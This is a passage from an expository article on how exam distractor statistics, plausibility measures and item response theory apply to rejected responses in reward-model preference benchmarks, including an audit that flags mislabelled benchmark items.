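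Rogausch, Hofer and Krebs (2010), in *Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations*, defend a fixed minimum selection rate of 1 percent for distractors. Usually no more than 5 percent of candidates fail the Swiss medical exams they studied, so a distractor that few people choose may still be drawing the candidates the exam is meant to identify. Their data give this some support, since candidates who chose a distractor with a selection rate under 1 percent typically scored 7.6 points below the median candidate, compared with 3.9 points for those who chose more popular distractors. However, 1 percent of roughly 620 candidates is about six people, and results for individual distractors varied greatly.

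### How many distractors function

Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, analysed 514 four-option items from seven nursing exams in Hong Kong. Of the 1,542 distractors, 52.2 percent met both parts of the standard definition of a functioning distractor, and 10.2 percent were chosen by nobody. All three distractors functioned in only 13.8 percent of the items, and none did in 12.3 percent. *Examination of the Quality of Multiple-choice Items on Classroom Tests* similarly found that 45 percent of 3,819 distractors from university courses in various subjects were flawed.

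Some of these classifications depend on very few people. Most of the nursing exams had 73 to 75 examinees, so a distractor failed the 5 percent rule if three people chose it and passed if four did.

The Swiss exams had far more candidates and a formal system for developing items, but their distractors did worse. Rogausch and colleagues studied 737 five-option items from 2005 to 2007. Of the 2,948 distractors, 68.3 percent were each chosen by fewer than 5 percent of candidates, and 31.5 percent by fewer than 1 percent. Only 21 items had four distractors that were each chosen by at least 5 percent of candidates.

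Poor writing is not the only possible reason. The following comparison uses the 5 percent part of the definition alone.

| Exam | Average share of correct answers | Distractors that at least 5% of examinees chose |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, Turin (Testa and colleagues) | 55% | 75% |
| Nursing, Hong Kong (Tarrant and colleagues) | 66% | 65% |
| Medicine, Switzerland (Rogausch and colleagues) | 76–80% in 2005 | 32% |

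Across the three exams, the easier the exam, the fewer distractors pass. Three exams can't establish a general rule, particularly since they differ in subject, authors and number of options. But this is the pattern we would expect if the objection to the 5 percent rule is right, so a count of functioning distractors is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the items are.

### Why three options are usually enough

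If most items have only one or two functioning distractors, developers could presumably leave out the rest. Michael Rodriguez reached this conclusion in a 2005 meta-analysis of 80 years of research. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his recommendation that items have "one correct option and two plausible distractors". According to Tarrant and colleagues, he found that cutting the options from four to three made items slightly easier (by about 0.04) and slightly increased discrimination (by 0.03) and reliability (by 0.02). *Reliability* is the consistency of the scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

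A blind guess is right 25 percent of the time with four options and 33 percent with three, but an examinee who can immediately rule out one of the four already has a 33 percent chance. Three-option items also save time. *A comparison of 3- and 4-option multiple-choice items* cites an estimate that up to 16 percent more items can fit into an hour of testing, and a test with more items is usually more reliable.

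Tarrant and colleagues simulated removing the least popular distractor from each item by randomly assigning the examinees who had chosen it to the remaining options. Average scores on the seven exams rose by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, average reliability fell from 0.76 to 0.75, and 11 examinees who had failed would have passed.

Random assignment is a convenient assumption, but people who lose their preferred wrong answer might instead recognise the right one. Rogausch and colleagues therefore also tested the opposite extreme, in which all of them switch to the right answer. On the internal medicine exam, removing one of the four distractors lowered reliability only from 0.74 to 0.72, while removing two lowered it to 0.62. The least popular distractor can therefore nearly always be removed, but the second least popular may be needed.

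One exception is an experiment in *A generative AI-driven interactive listening assessment task* with 150 language-test items, each in a four-option and a five-option version that at least 250 people took. The five-option version had higher average discrimination (0.25 compared with 0.22) and took people only about two seconds longer. Unlike the simulations, this experiment used real answers to both versions. A third good distractor does no harm, but three options is a good default because item writers usually run out of plausible wrong answers.

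### Functioning distractors and discrimination

In the nursing exams, items with more functioning distractors discriminated better. On the largest exam, the average point-biserial correlation rose from 0.09 for items with no functioning distractors to 0.28 for items with three. Tarrant and colleagues warn against reading much into this because the definition of a functioning distractor already includes discrimination. The worked table shows this overlap, since the key's discrimination index is the sum of the distractors' values with the sign reversed.

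Vij, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education*, avoided that part of the problem by counting a distractor as functioning if at least 5 percent of users chose it. They studied the first answers of 76 users of an online question bank for dentistry students. Their main analysis covered the 691 items that at least 30 of these users had tried. To calculate discrimination, they ranked the users who answered each item by their results on the other items, then compared the top and bottom thirds.

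Vij and colleagues found that the number of functioning distractors correlated with discrimination (r = 0.53). But easy items tend to have few functioning distractors and low discrimination, and these items were easy, with an average of 82.5% of examinees answering correctly. After the researchers controlled for difficulty and other features, the association was no longer statistically significant (p-value 0.078). A measure of how evenly incorrect responses were spread across the distractors was still significantly associated with discrimination (p-value 0.013).

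Discrimination was also very unstable for individual items. When the researchers randomly split each item's users in half and calculated the index separately for each half, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.15. Over 50 random splits, 78.4 percent of the items changed grade at least once on the researchers' scale from "problematic" to "excellent". Half the users give a noisier result than all of them, but even after a standard correction for this, 2r / (1 + r), the estimate suggests a reliability of only about 0.26 for the full data. The index was unstable because each item had few users. A typical item had 33, so the top and bottom groups had 11 each, and one different answer could change the index by 0.09. The correlation of 0.53 describes a pattern across hundreds of items, but the data can't show whether any particular item is good.

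Not all studies find the same pattern. *Item analysis* (Rezigalla, Eleragi and colleagues, 2024) reports a weak negative correlation between distractor efficiency and discrimination (r = −0.26). A popular distractor lowers discrimination if it attracts strong examinees, so popularity alone is not a sign of quality.

### Exam items written with AI

Two studies from August 2026 compared AI-assisted exam items with items written by human experts. In both, people edited the AI's drafts, so the results don't show how well a model writes distractors without human editing.

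*Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine* (Sze, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested 73 doctors in Singapore who were preparing for a specialist exam. ChatGPT-5.1 drafted 30 five-option items, which clinicians checked and edited. Educators wrote another 30 on the same topics. Every doctor answered all 60 without knowing which items were AI-drafted.

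*AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026) used a real Swiss exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. GPT-4o wrote 90 drafts, of which 45 passed initial screening and 23 passed review by a board that didn't know their origin. The exam committee used 12, along with 14 new items by experts and 89 analysed items from earlier exams. Of the 304 candidates, 166 were at a basic stage of training and 138 at a specialist stage.

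| | Sze and colleagues | Anschuetz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average p, AI-assisted items | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Average p, expert items | 0.70 | 0.74 (new), 0.69 (reused) |
| Average discrimination, AI-assisted items | 0.09 | 0.24 (basic), 0.15 (specialist) |
| Average discrimination, expert items | 0.18 | New: 0.19 and 0.15; reused: 0.23 and 0.17 |
| Items with weak distractors | At least three non-functioning: 17 of 30 AI-assisted, 13 of 30 expert | No functioning distractor, specialists: 6 of 11 AI-assisted, 2 of 11 new, 5 of 56 reused |

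The AI-assisted items were harder than the expert items in Singapore and easier in Switzerland. The doctors in Singapore scored an average of 19.1 out of 30 on the AI-assisted items and 21.1 on the expert items, a highly significant difference (P < .001). But when the researchers compared the difficulty of the items, the same gap was not significant (P = .29). These doctors did find this set of AI-assisted items harder, but 30 items of each kind are too few to conclude that AI-assisted items are harder in general. The significant difference in Switzerland also came from an analysis of candidates' scores, with only 12 AI-assisted items, so it doesn't show that AI-assisted items are easier in general.

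Neither study established a difference in discrimination. In Singapore the p value was .04, but the researchers had set a stricter threshold of .025 because they were running two tests. They still consider the result meaningful because the AI-assisted items also had lower reliability (0.38 compared with 0.60) and their distractors looked worse. These measures all come from the same answers, so they don't independently confirm the result. The Swiss study found no sign of a difference (p = .659), but a test of 12 items could easily miss a gap as large as Singapore's.

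The evidence on distractors is also mixed. In Singapore, AI-assisted and expert items did not differ significantly in the number of non-functioning distractors (P = .46). Fourteen AI-assisted items and nine expert items had at least one distractor that stronger doctors were more likely to choose, but this difference was not significant either (P = .41). Sze and colleagues identified these distractors with the usual point-biserial correlation, so some may be false alarms of the kind Attali and Fraenkel described.

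In Switzerland, the AI-assisted items were significantly more likely to have no functioning distractor. But about 85 percent of candidates answered these items correctly, which left an average of under 4 percent for each of the four distractors. The items may have been easy because the distractors were weak, or the topics may have been so easy that too few candidates chose wrong answers for the distractors to pass the 5 percent rule. The adjusted threshold would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anschuetz and colleagues did not report it.

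### What carries over to rejected responses

A preference pair has only one distractor, so the distractor's discrimination is always equal and opposite to the key's. Suppose 90 percent of the stronger reward models and 60 percent of the weaker ones rank a pair correctly. The chosen response then has a discrimination of +0.30 and the rejected response −0.30, so analyzing the rejected response separately would add nothing. Distractor statistics are more useful for benchmarks such as RewardBench 2, which have several rejected responses per prompt, because they show which rejected response causes the errors.

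A rejected response that no model ranks first adds no information about which models are better. Kehoe advises test developers to replace or remove distractors that nobody chooses, and the same advice makes sense for a benchmark. One obviously bad response in a set of four also makes it easier to guess the right one among the rest. In training, such a response has little effect once the reward model has learned to reject it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair pushes the two scores apart with a strength proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model assigns to the correct ranking. A pair with P = 0.99 therefore pushes a fiftieth as hard as one with P = 0.50.

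The Swiss argument for keeping unpopular distractors may also apply to preference pairs. A pair that almost every model ranks correctly is of little use for ranking models, but it can still be worth including if a developer wants to check that a model never makes a particular serious mistake.

If the strongest models prefer a rejected response, its label may be wrong. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek give an example of this pattern in an exam item. The answer marked correct attracts 70 percent of low scorers but only 20 percent of high scorers, while one distractor attracts 30 percent of low scorers and 80 percent of high scorers, so that distractor is probably the real key. Popularity alone would not justify that conclusion, because Sadler's question about summer also had a distractor far more popular than the key, and its key was correct.

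The statistics can help identify responses for review, but someone still has to read the responses and decide which is better before correcting a label. If a developer tests ten reward models and compares the best three with the worst three, a change in one of those six models' verdicts changes the discrimination index by 0.33. The best three may also rely on the same shortcut, as in the stock-phrase example, and all prefer the same bad response.

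## Measuring whether a wrong answer is plausible

Exam statistics show which wrong answers people chose, but only after the exam. A developer who generates thousands of wrong answers wants to know this in advance, so researchers use many substitutes for counting choices. Most of these substitutes measure something slightly different from plausibility, and few studies check them against what people or models choose.

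### Plausible to whom?

Consider this question: "A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together. The bat costs 1.00 dollar. How much does the ball cost?" The answer is 10 cents. The question resembles a famous puzzle in which the bat costs one dollar more than the ball and the answer is 5 cents. Suppose 100 schoolchildren each answer the question once and a small language model answers it 100 times, with these invented results.

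| Option | Schoolchildren | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (key) | 74 | 74 |
| 2.10 dollars | 22 | 2 |
| 5 cents | 4 | 24 |
| 400 dollars | 0 | 0 |

Some of the children see the word "together" and add the two numbers. The famous puzzle appeared many times in the small model's training data, and the model repeats the puzzle's answer. No common mistake leads to 400 dollars, so nobody chooses it.

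The *plausibility* of a wrong answer is how likely a stated population of people or models is to mistake it for the right one. Asking whether 5 cents is a plausible answer therefore makes sense only if we say who is answering.

The question is equally difficult for the children and the model, because 26 of 100 answers are wrong in each column. A method could predict exactly how many children will answer the question wrongly without indicating which wrong answer they will choose, because difficulty is a property of the whole question and plausibility is a property of a single option.

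Plausibility also differs from fluency and from similarity to the key. "The ball costs 400 dollars" is a fluent sentence, but the answer is implausible. The answer most similar to the key, "a dime", is correct. "11 cents" is much closer to the key than 2.10 dollars, but a child has no obvious way of arriving at it.

Test developers often look for plausible wrong answers by working through likely mistakes. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026), a language model helps trace each wrong option of a maths item back to a faulty step. One option comes from inverting a rate, another from putting the wrong number on the right-hand side of an equation, and a third from making both errors. A person then checks that the faulty steps produce the option. This proves that the mistakes can lead to the wrong answer, but not that many students make them.

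### Counting choices and asking experts

The most direct measure is the observed choice rate:

plausibility of an option in a group = people in the group who choose it / people in the group who answer

The children's rate for 2.10 dollars is 22 percent. Dividing by the number of wrong answers instead gives 22/26, or 85 percent, which removes the effect of the item's difficulty. Both figures are unreliable if few people answer, and both depend on the other options. If the developer deleted 2.10 dollars, some of the children who chose it would probably switch to 5 cents. The rate for 5 cents would then rise, although neither that option nor the children had changed.

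*From Model to Classroom* (Leite, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues, 2025) used both choice rates and expert ratings to compare four sets of reading questions for Portuguese primary schools. A publisher's human authors wrote one set, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 each wrote one in a single step, and a two-step method produced the fourth, with a small model writing the questions and Gemma 2 adding the answers. Eighteen teachers and publishing staff reviewed 180 questions without knowing who had written them. The 124 questions that passed went to 284 pupils, with about 45 answering each one.

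The experts rated the human-written distractors most plausible, at an average of 3.93 out of 5, and Gemma 2's least plausible, at 3.61, but the differences between the four sources were not statistically significant (p = 0.134). Every distractor attracted at least one pupil in 19 of 33 human-written questions (57.6 percent), 17 of 33 from Gemma 2 (51.5 percent), 15 of 33 from GPT-4o (45.5 percent) and 9 of 25 from the two-step method (36.0 percent). The human-written questions did best again, but only by two questions over Gemma 2. This criterion is even more lenient than the usual 5 percent rule, because a distractor counts if a single careless pupil chooses it.

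Experts' ratings can be wrong because experts have to imagine not knowing something they know. Leite and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the difficulty experts perceived and the difficulty pupils experienced. The language models' difficulty ratings of finished questions agreed better with the experts than with the pupils. A model that looks accurate when compared with experts can therefore look much less accurate when compared with pupils.

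Lee, Kim and Jo (2025) tested expert judgement more directly in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*. Their computing questions came from a South Korean learning platform where hundreds of students had answered each one. For each of 60 pairs of distractors, two professors picked the one they thought more students had chosen. They were right 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

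### Asking a model to judge

A language model can do the professors' task far more cheaply. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason about what students might misunderstand, it picked the more popular distractor 64.0 percent of the time on the full test set. When they instead had it simulate a discussion between two teachers, it did so 50.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. A judge's rating therefore contains some information about students, but how much depends heavily on the instructions.

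Many projects use such ratings without this kind of check. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds science benchmarks for language models and has a model write the distractors. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 500 of the resulting questions from 1 to 10. The distractors averaged 8.7 for resisting elimination through superficial cues and 7.9 for scientific plausibility. Given only the options and a simplified question, without the supporting scientific context, the judge answered 22 percent correctly, which is close to chance.

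The 22 percent accuracy is evidence against obvious giveaways, but it doesn't show that the distractors are plausible, because four equally meaningless options would also produce accuracy near chance. To find out whether the distractors attract anyone, Gu and colleagues would have needed to count how often test-takers chose each wrong option. Ten language models took SciCustom's tests, and their rankings correlated with those from expert-written tests at between 0.42 and 0.89. That supports the benchmarks as a whole, but the paper doesn't report which wrong options the models chose, so it provides no check on the two scores.

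A judge can also express its opinion as a probability. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) ask a model whether an answer is correct and calculate

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

from the probabilities of the two replies. Their aim is to find out how far to trust the model's own answer, so they have the model write alternatives to it and score each one separately. The weakness of P(True) is that a model tends to accept whatever claim it reads when it knows little about the subject. It might give a probability of 0.6 to a person's being born in 1980 and another 0.6 to the same person's being born in 1990. Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for this by dividing each score by the total, which gives 0.5 for each year. They also reduce the weight of alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the original answer.

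In this case, the relevant population is the model itself, and its actual choice is the answer it would generate. Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared generation likelihood with P(True) on 1,000 trivia questions, each with ten candidate answers. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate also had the highest P(True) on only 592 questions. Even for a single model, the answer it rates most likely to be true is an unreliable guide to the answer it will generate.

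### The probability of an answer

Instead of asking for an opinion, a researcher can read off the probability that a model assigns to each option. There are two common ways to do this. The model can see the question with all the options and assign a probability to each letter, A to D. Alternatively, it can see only the question, and the researcher calculates how probable each answer's text is as a continuation:

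L = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T) / T

Here p₁ to p_T are the probabilities of the answer's T tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. Dividing by T stops long answers from scoring badly merely because they are long.

The text method mixes plausibility with fluency. Suppose a model gives "400" a probability of 0.001 and the following word "dollars" 0.9. The average log probability corresponds to 0.03 per token. Adding the predictable words "in total", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, raises this to 0.14 without making the answer any less absurd.

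Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested both methods on 3,202 four-option questions from six subjects, each with answers from at least 50 students. They correlated the probabilities that models assigned to the wrong options with the shares of students who chose them. The correlations in their main comparison were 0.28 to 0.37 for letters and 0.13 to 0.18 for text. Letters may do better because the model can compare the options, as the students can. Still, a correlation of 0.37 is too weak a basis for deciding whether to keep a particular distractor.

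### Comparing texts

Some measures need neither test-takers nor a judge. *Embedding similarity* converts two texts into lists of numbers, a and b, that represent their meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Pupils' results give little support to the common assumption among researchers that a distractor is more tempting if it is more similar to the key. Leite and colleagues split their questions at the median similarity between key and distractors. The average share of wrong answers was 24.0 percent in the more similar half and 19.5 percent in the other, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.247). Questions that were more similar to their options had more wrong answers (p = 0.029), but the researchers tested five features against the pupils' results, and five unrelated tests have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one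 significant result by luck. A generator can also maximise a score based on similarity to the key by writing a paraphrase of the key.

Another approach is to count how often a generator reproduces human-written distractors. *Precision at 1*, for example, is the share of questions on which the generator's first distractor matches a human-written one. This measure gives full credit for matching a useless distractor and none for producing a good one that the human author didn't think of.

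Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026) show in *Beyond Fine-Tuning* that judging distractors by whether they match human-written ones can be misleading. They gave GPT-3.5 five similar questions as examples and asked it for distractors on six datasets. Its first distractor matched a human-written one only 20 to 35 percent of the time. Yet six academics and doctors who rated 30 questions preferred the model's distractors to the originals on relevance (4.14 against 3.73 out of 5), difficulty (3.51 against 3.28) and fluency (4.78 against 4.58). Rating these qualities separately is sensible, since a fluent distractor can be far too easy. However, the difficulty score is still the raters' opinion about test-takers, and the study had no human test-takers.

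A distractor might also be tempting because it is familiar. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measure how prominent each option is in Wikipedia. They search for all the options together, without the question, and assign each of the five closest passages to the option it most resembles. If the options are Paris, Tallinn and Antananarivo, and four of the five passages are mainly about Paris, then Paris has a prevalence of 0.8.

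They checked this measure against real exam results for 1,086 questions in biopsychology and immunopharmacology. The prevalence of the key relative to the distractors had almost no correlation with the share of students who answered correctly (between −0.05 and 0.03). Prevalence was no better as a measure of familiarity. When 106 people picked the option they thought most of the public would recognise, the correlation with prevalence was close to zero or negative. People don't write much about what everyone knows. For example, Zotos and colleagues cite a finding that "green banana" is far more common in books than "yellow banana".

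### Do models know what tempts people?

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, asked whether language models could replace the people who try out new exam questions. They gave 18 models 549 questions from a US school assessment and 504 from Cambridge English reading exams. To cancel out any preference for a particular letter, they presented each question four times with the options in different positions and averaged the probabilities. They then compared these with the shares of people who had chosen each option, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With p for the people's share of an option and q for the model's, it is

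KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

A perfect match gives a divergence of zero. For the bat and ball question, the small model's answers have a divergence of 0.46 from the children's. A crude baseline that gives the key 74 percent and splits the rest equally among the three distractors has a divergence of only 0.17. The small model gets the key's share exactly right, but it predicts the children's mistakes worse than this baseline, which uses no information about the individual distractors.

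The real results were similar. Large models were good at finding the key, but almost none did significantly better than a baseline that treated all distractors alike. The exceptions were a few very large models on the easiest Cambridge questions. These are best-case results, because the researchers adjusted each model's confidence to fit the same human answers they tested it on.

Liu and colleagues are more optimistic. When the models in their study answered wrongly, they picked the students' most popular distractor 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice among three. They also calculate an alignment score, which is the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer divided by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. Three of the smallest models scored between 0.73 and 0.78, but random picking can score almost as high. In the paper's own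 example, 30, 20 and 15 percent of students choose the three distractors, and picking one at random would score 0.72 on average.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can favour the right distractor more often than chance and still estimate the shares less accurately than the crude baseline. Models' mistakes overlap with people's, but not enough for models to replace a trial on real test-takers.

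Models resemble one another much more than they resemble people. Säuberli and colleagues found that the probabilities different models gave to correct answers were far more similar to each other than to human results. Zotos and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked five models from three families to write new distractors for four sets of questions and counted identical ones. The models' distractors often matched one another but generally differed from the human-written ones. Asking several models therefore adds less variety than developers might hope, and distractors that all of them produce don't necessarily reflect what students believe.

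Having a model play a student has not solved the problem. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), simulated students predicted the difficulty of maths questions well, but their most popular wrong answer matched that of real students on only about 31 to 47 percent of questions, which the paper calls modestly above chance. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) reports moderate success at predicting the most common wrong answer and much less at predicting the rarest. Predicting the rarest matters to a developer who wants to delete distractors that nobody would choose.

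Part of the difficulty is that simulated students give up their mistakes too easily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played a student with a particular misconception and then received feedback from a teacher. A realistic student should change their answer mainly when the feedback addresses the misconception, but the models corrected themselves at nearly the same high rate when the feedback was generic or addressed a different error.

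More capable models may not be better at simulating students' mistakes. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, most of the models that were weaker at maths simulated students better than the stronger ones did. A model that rarely makes a particular mistake has to reconstruct it from descriptions of how people go wrong.

In *Synthetic Student Responses*, Hoyl (2026) trained a neural network on 178,031 answers from Chilean students instead of relying on role-play. Its inputs included a language model's ratings of how plausible the distractors were. On 470 new questions, the predicted difficulties correlated with the real ones at 0.78, about as accurate as an estimate from 5,818 real answers, or about 12 per question. However, the network predicts only whether a student will be right or wrong. For the bat-and-ball question, it could at best predict that there would be 26 wrong answers, not how many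 would be 2.10 dollars and how many 5 cents.

### Training on students' choices

Lee and colleagues trained a model to write distractors that students would choose. They first trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to predict which of two distractors students would choose more often, using 444 questions with known choice rates. This ranker was right on 67.5 percent of test pairs, slightly more accurate than GPT-4o. On the 60 pairs that the professors had also judged, the ranker scored 70 percent and the professors scored 71.7 percent.

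GPT-4o then wrote three new distractors for each question, and the ranker placed them among the human-written ones. Lee and colleagues used the ranking to train a generator with DPO on pairs of wrong answers, with the more tempting answer in each pair labeled "chosen".

In most comparisons, the ranker that had ranked the training data also scored the generator's output. The independent evidence comes from 15 university students who answered 40 questions, each with one distractor from each of four generators.

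| Generator | Times students chose its distractor | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with DPO | 86 | 0.212 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82 | 0.162 |
| Trained on examples only | 74 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o | 45 | 0.119 |

Students picked almost twice as many wrong answers from the DPO generator as from GPT-4o, but only four more than from GPT-3.5. With 15 students, the lead over GPT-3.5 could easily be chance. The result for GPT-4o is another sign that a stronger model doesn't necessarily write more tempting mistakes.

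Rankers may also need training data from the subject they are used for. Lee and colleagues retrained an earlier ranker, which had performed well on maths questions, on their computing data. The retrained ranker scored 48.8 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Their own method also lost its advantage on English exam questions, where a ranker trained on 88 items scored 57.3 percent and GPT-4o scored 60.8 percent.

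### A population that keeps changing

A reward model scores the responses of the model in training, called the *policy*, so the errors that matter are usually the policy's own rather than those of schoolchildren. If the policy is the small model from the example, a pair that contrasts 10 cents with 5 cents is useful, but one that contrasts 10 cents with 2.10 dollars covers a mistake the policy hardly ever makes, even if many children make it.

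A developer can easily find out which wrong answers a policy gives by sampling its answers and checking them. Long responses rarely repeat word for word, so the developer has to group the wrong ones by type of mistake.

The developer has to measure both how often the policy produces an error and how the reward model scores it. A mistake does the most damage if the policy makes it often and the reward model scores it above a correct answer, because reinforcement learning will then make it more common. Inferring one measurement from the other is risky, since the two often differed even within a single model in Wang and Stengel-Eskin's test, with 592 matches out of 1,000.

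Both measurements also go out of date. Suppose the reward model correctly prefers 10 cents, and after several rounds of training the policy answers 5 cents once in 100 attempts instead of 24 times. The rejected response is no longer a plausible error for the policy, and the pair provides little information about the mistakes that remain. The policy may have started to give the right price with a false explanation, an error that was too rare to appear in the first survey. The developer therefore has to collect new errors as training proceeds.

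## Preference benchmarks as tests, and "wrong" answers that are right

A rejected response is only useful if it is worse than the chosen one. Some preference benchmarks contain many pairs for which this isn't true, and a reward model with good judgement loses points on them. A *miskeyed item* is one whose marked answer is wrong or no better than the alternative. Reading every pair would expose these items. To narrow the search, Land and Bikel used *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams, to look for items on which stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones do.

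### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each item a curve that shows the probability of a correct answer at every level of ability. A model answers a preference pair correctly by picking the chosen response. The two-parameter version of the curve is

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The difficulty, b, is the ability at which a test-taker has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. If a is 2 and b is 0.5, a model with an ability of 0.5 has a 50 percent chance, a model at 1.5 has an 88 percent chance, and a model at −0.5 has a 12 percent chance. If a were only 0.5, the chances of the last two models would be 62 and 38 percent, so the item would separate them much less sharply.

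The ability scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged. Land and Bikel set the average ability of their models to about 0 and the standard deviation to about 1. A model with an ability of 1.5 is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above the average of that group.

Ability also differs from accuracy. *Position* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores mean, points out that two equally accurate models can receive different ability estimates if they fail items that differ in discrimination. Suppose a test has two questions of difficulty 0, with discriminations of 2 and 0.5. A model that answers only the first correctly has a most likely ability of 0.86, while one that answers only the second correctly has a most likely ability of −0.86, although both score 50 percent.

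The two-parameter curve falls to zero for very weak test-takers, but a coin toss ranks half of all preference pairs correctly. The four-parameter version therefore adds a floor, c, and a ceiling, d:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The floor is about 0.5 for a pair and 0.25 for a prompt with four responses. The ceiling is the probability the curve approaches as ability rises, and it can be below 1 if even very strong test-takers sometimes slip. According to *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), the slope at θ = b is a(1 − c)/4 when the ceiling is 1, where a is the discrimination and c is the floor. With a discrimination of 2, the slope is 0.5 if nobody can guess the answer, 0.375 with four responses and 0.25 with two.

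### What a swapped label looks like

Suppose a sound pair has a discrimination of 2, a difficulty of 0.5, a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 1, and someone swaps its labels by mistake. Every correct verdict now counts as an error, so the probability of agreeing with the label becomes 1 − P, or 0.5 − 0.5 × σ(a(θ − b)). This is the four-parameter curve with the same floor but a ceiling of 0. The table compares the mislabeled pair with a much harder sound pair, which has a difficulty of 2.

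| Ability | Sound pair | Harder sound pair | First pair with its labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 56% | 50% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 52% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 94% | 63% | 6% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 87% | 1% |

The weakest models score close to chance on both the harder pair and the mislabeled one. Stronger models eventually solve the harder pair, but on the mislabeled pair they disagree with the wrong label more and more often. Whether accuracy rises or falls as models get stronger distinguishes these cases much better than a low overall score does.

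### The audit of seven benchmarks

Six of the 114 models in Land and Bikel's audit were reward models. The 20,986 items came from seven benchmarks, four of which contain preference data: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and multiple-choice versions of the maths collections MATH and GSM8K. To avoid near-duplicates, the researchers chose models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

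Land and Bikel set aside 137 items on which the most common answer was a tie or invalid, and the 8 percent on which the generative models were unanimous. Most of the unanimous items are like exam questions whose distractors nobody picks. But on 27 items, all the generative models rejected the label. Land and Bikel read these items and judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be matters of taste.

They analysed the remaining 19,164 items in two stages.

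1. They estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which generally stronger models did better. Including the other items at this stage would have let wrong labels distort the abilities.
2. They held the abilities fixed and fitted two curves to every item, one with a ceiling of 1 and one with a ceiling of 0. The difficulty, discrimination and floor could adjust each time.

The score for each item compares the two fits:

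Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that a curve assigns to the models' actual answers. A positive score means the curve with a ceiling of 0 fits better, so the label is suspect. Suppose four models with the abilities in the table judge a pair, and only the weakest agrees with the label. The curve for the sound pair gives their answers probabilities of 0.56, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01, and the average logarithm is about −2.4. The curve for the swapped labels gives 0.44, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.99, and the average logarithm is about −0.3, so Δℓ is about 2.1. Scores in the audit were much smaller, partly because both curves could adjust to the answers. The suspect items printed in the paper score below 0.4.

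A single fit with a free ceiling works less well. It gave 12,357 items a ceiling of almost exactly 1 and another 151 a ceiling of almost exactly 0, so the ceiling was of little use for ranking items within either group. The fitting procedure also sometimes settled on a poor solution. One mislabelled item from RewardBench 2 received a ceiling of 0.73 even though stronger models agreed with its label less often.

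The score was positive for 874 items, or 5 percent. Having people review about 20,000 items was impractical, so Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 to check these flags. They gave it each item with up to three strong models' arguments for the label and up to three for the leading alternative. GPT-5.4 classed the label as correct, wrong or subjective, where "subjective" meant that both answers were acceptable. With subjective items left out, 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious items were mislabelled. Of all 874 flagged items, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged ones.

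The 95 percent figure is therefore a rate of agreement with a strong model that had read other strong models' arguments. This is not fully independent evidence, because the audit is designed to find labels that strong models reject. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking of items almost unchanged, so its answers did not produce the result, but it may still share biases with the other models. Land and Bikel also read every item with a score above 0.05, except those in GPQA, and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes defended a label when both answers were acceptable.

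A developer could get most of the benefit without IRT. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models reject the label gave 91.5 percent precision in the top 200. Counting all models equally gave only 73.5 percent, so which models are counted matters more than the exact formula. The IRT method also needs a large panel. Its precision in the top 100 was 98 percent with all 114 models, 97 percent with 57, 90 percent with 29 and 71 percent with seven.

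### How better answers end up as "wrong" ones

The share of suspect labels varied greatly with the way a benchmark's developers had obtained the wrong responses.

| Part of a benchmark | Source of the wrong responses | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, hard | Inserted errors, with the wrong response in a more elaborate style | 32% |
| RM-Bench chat, normal | Inserted errors, with matched styles | 13% |
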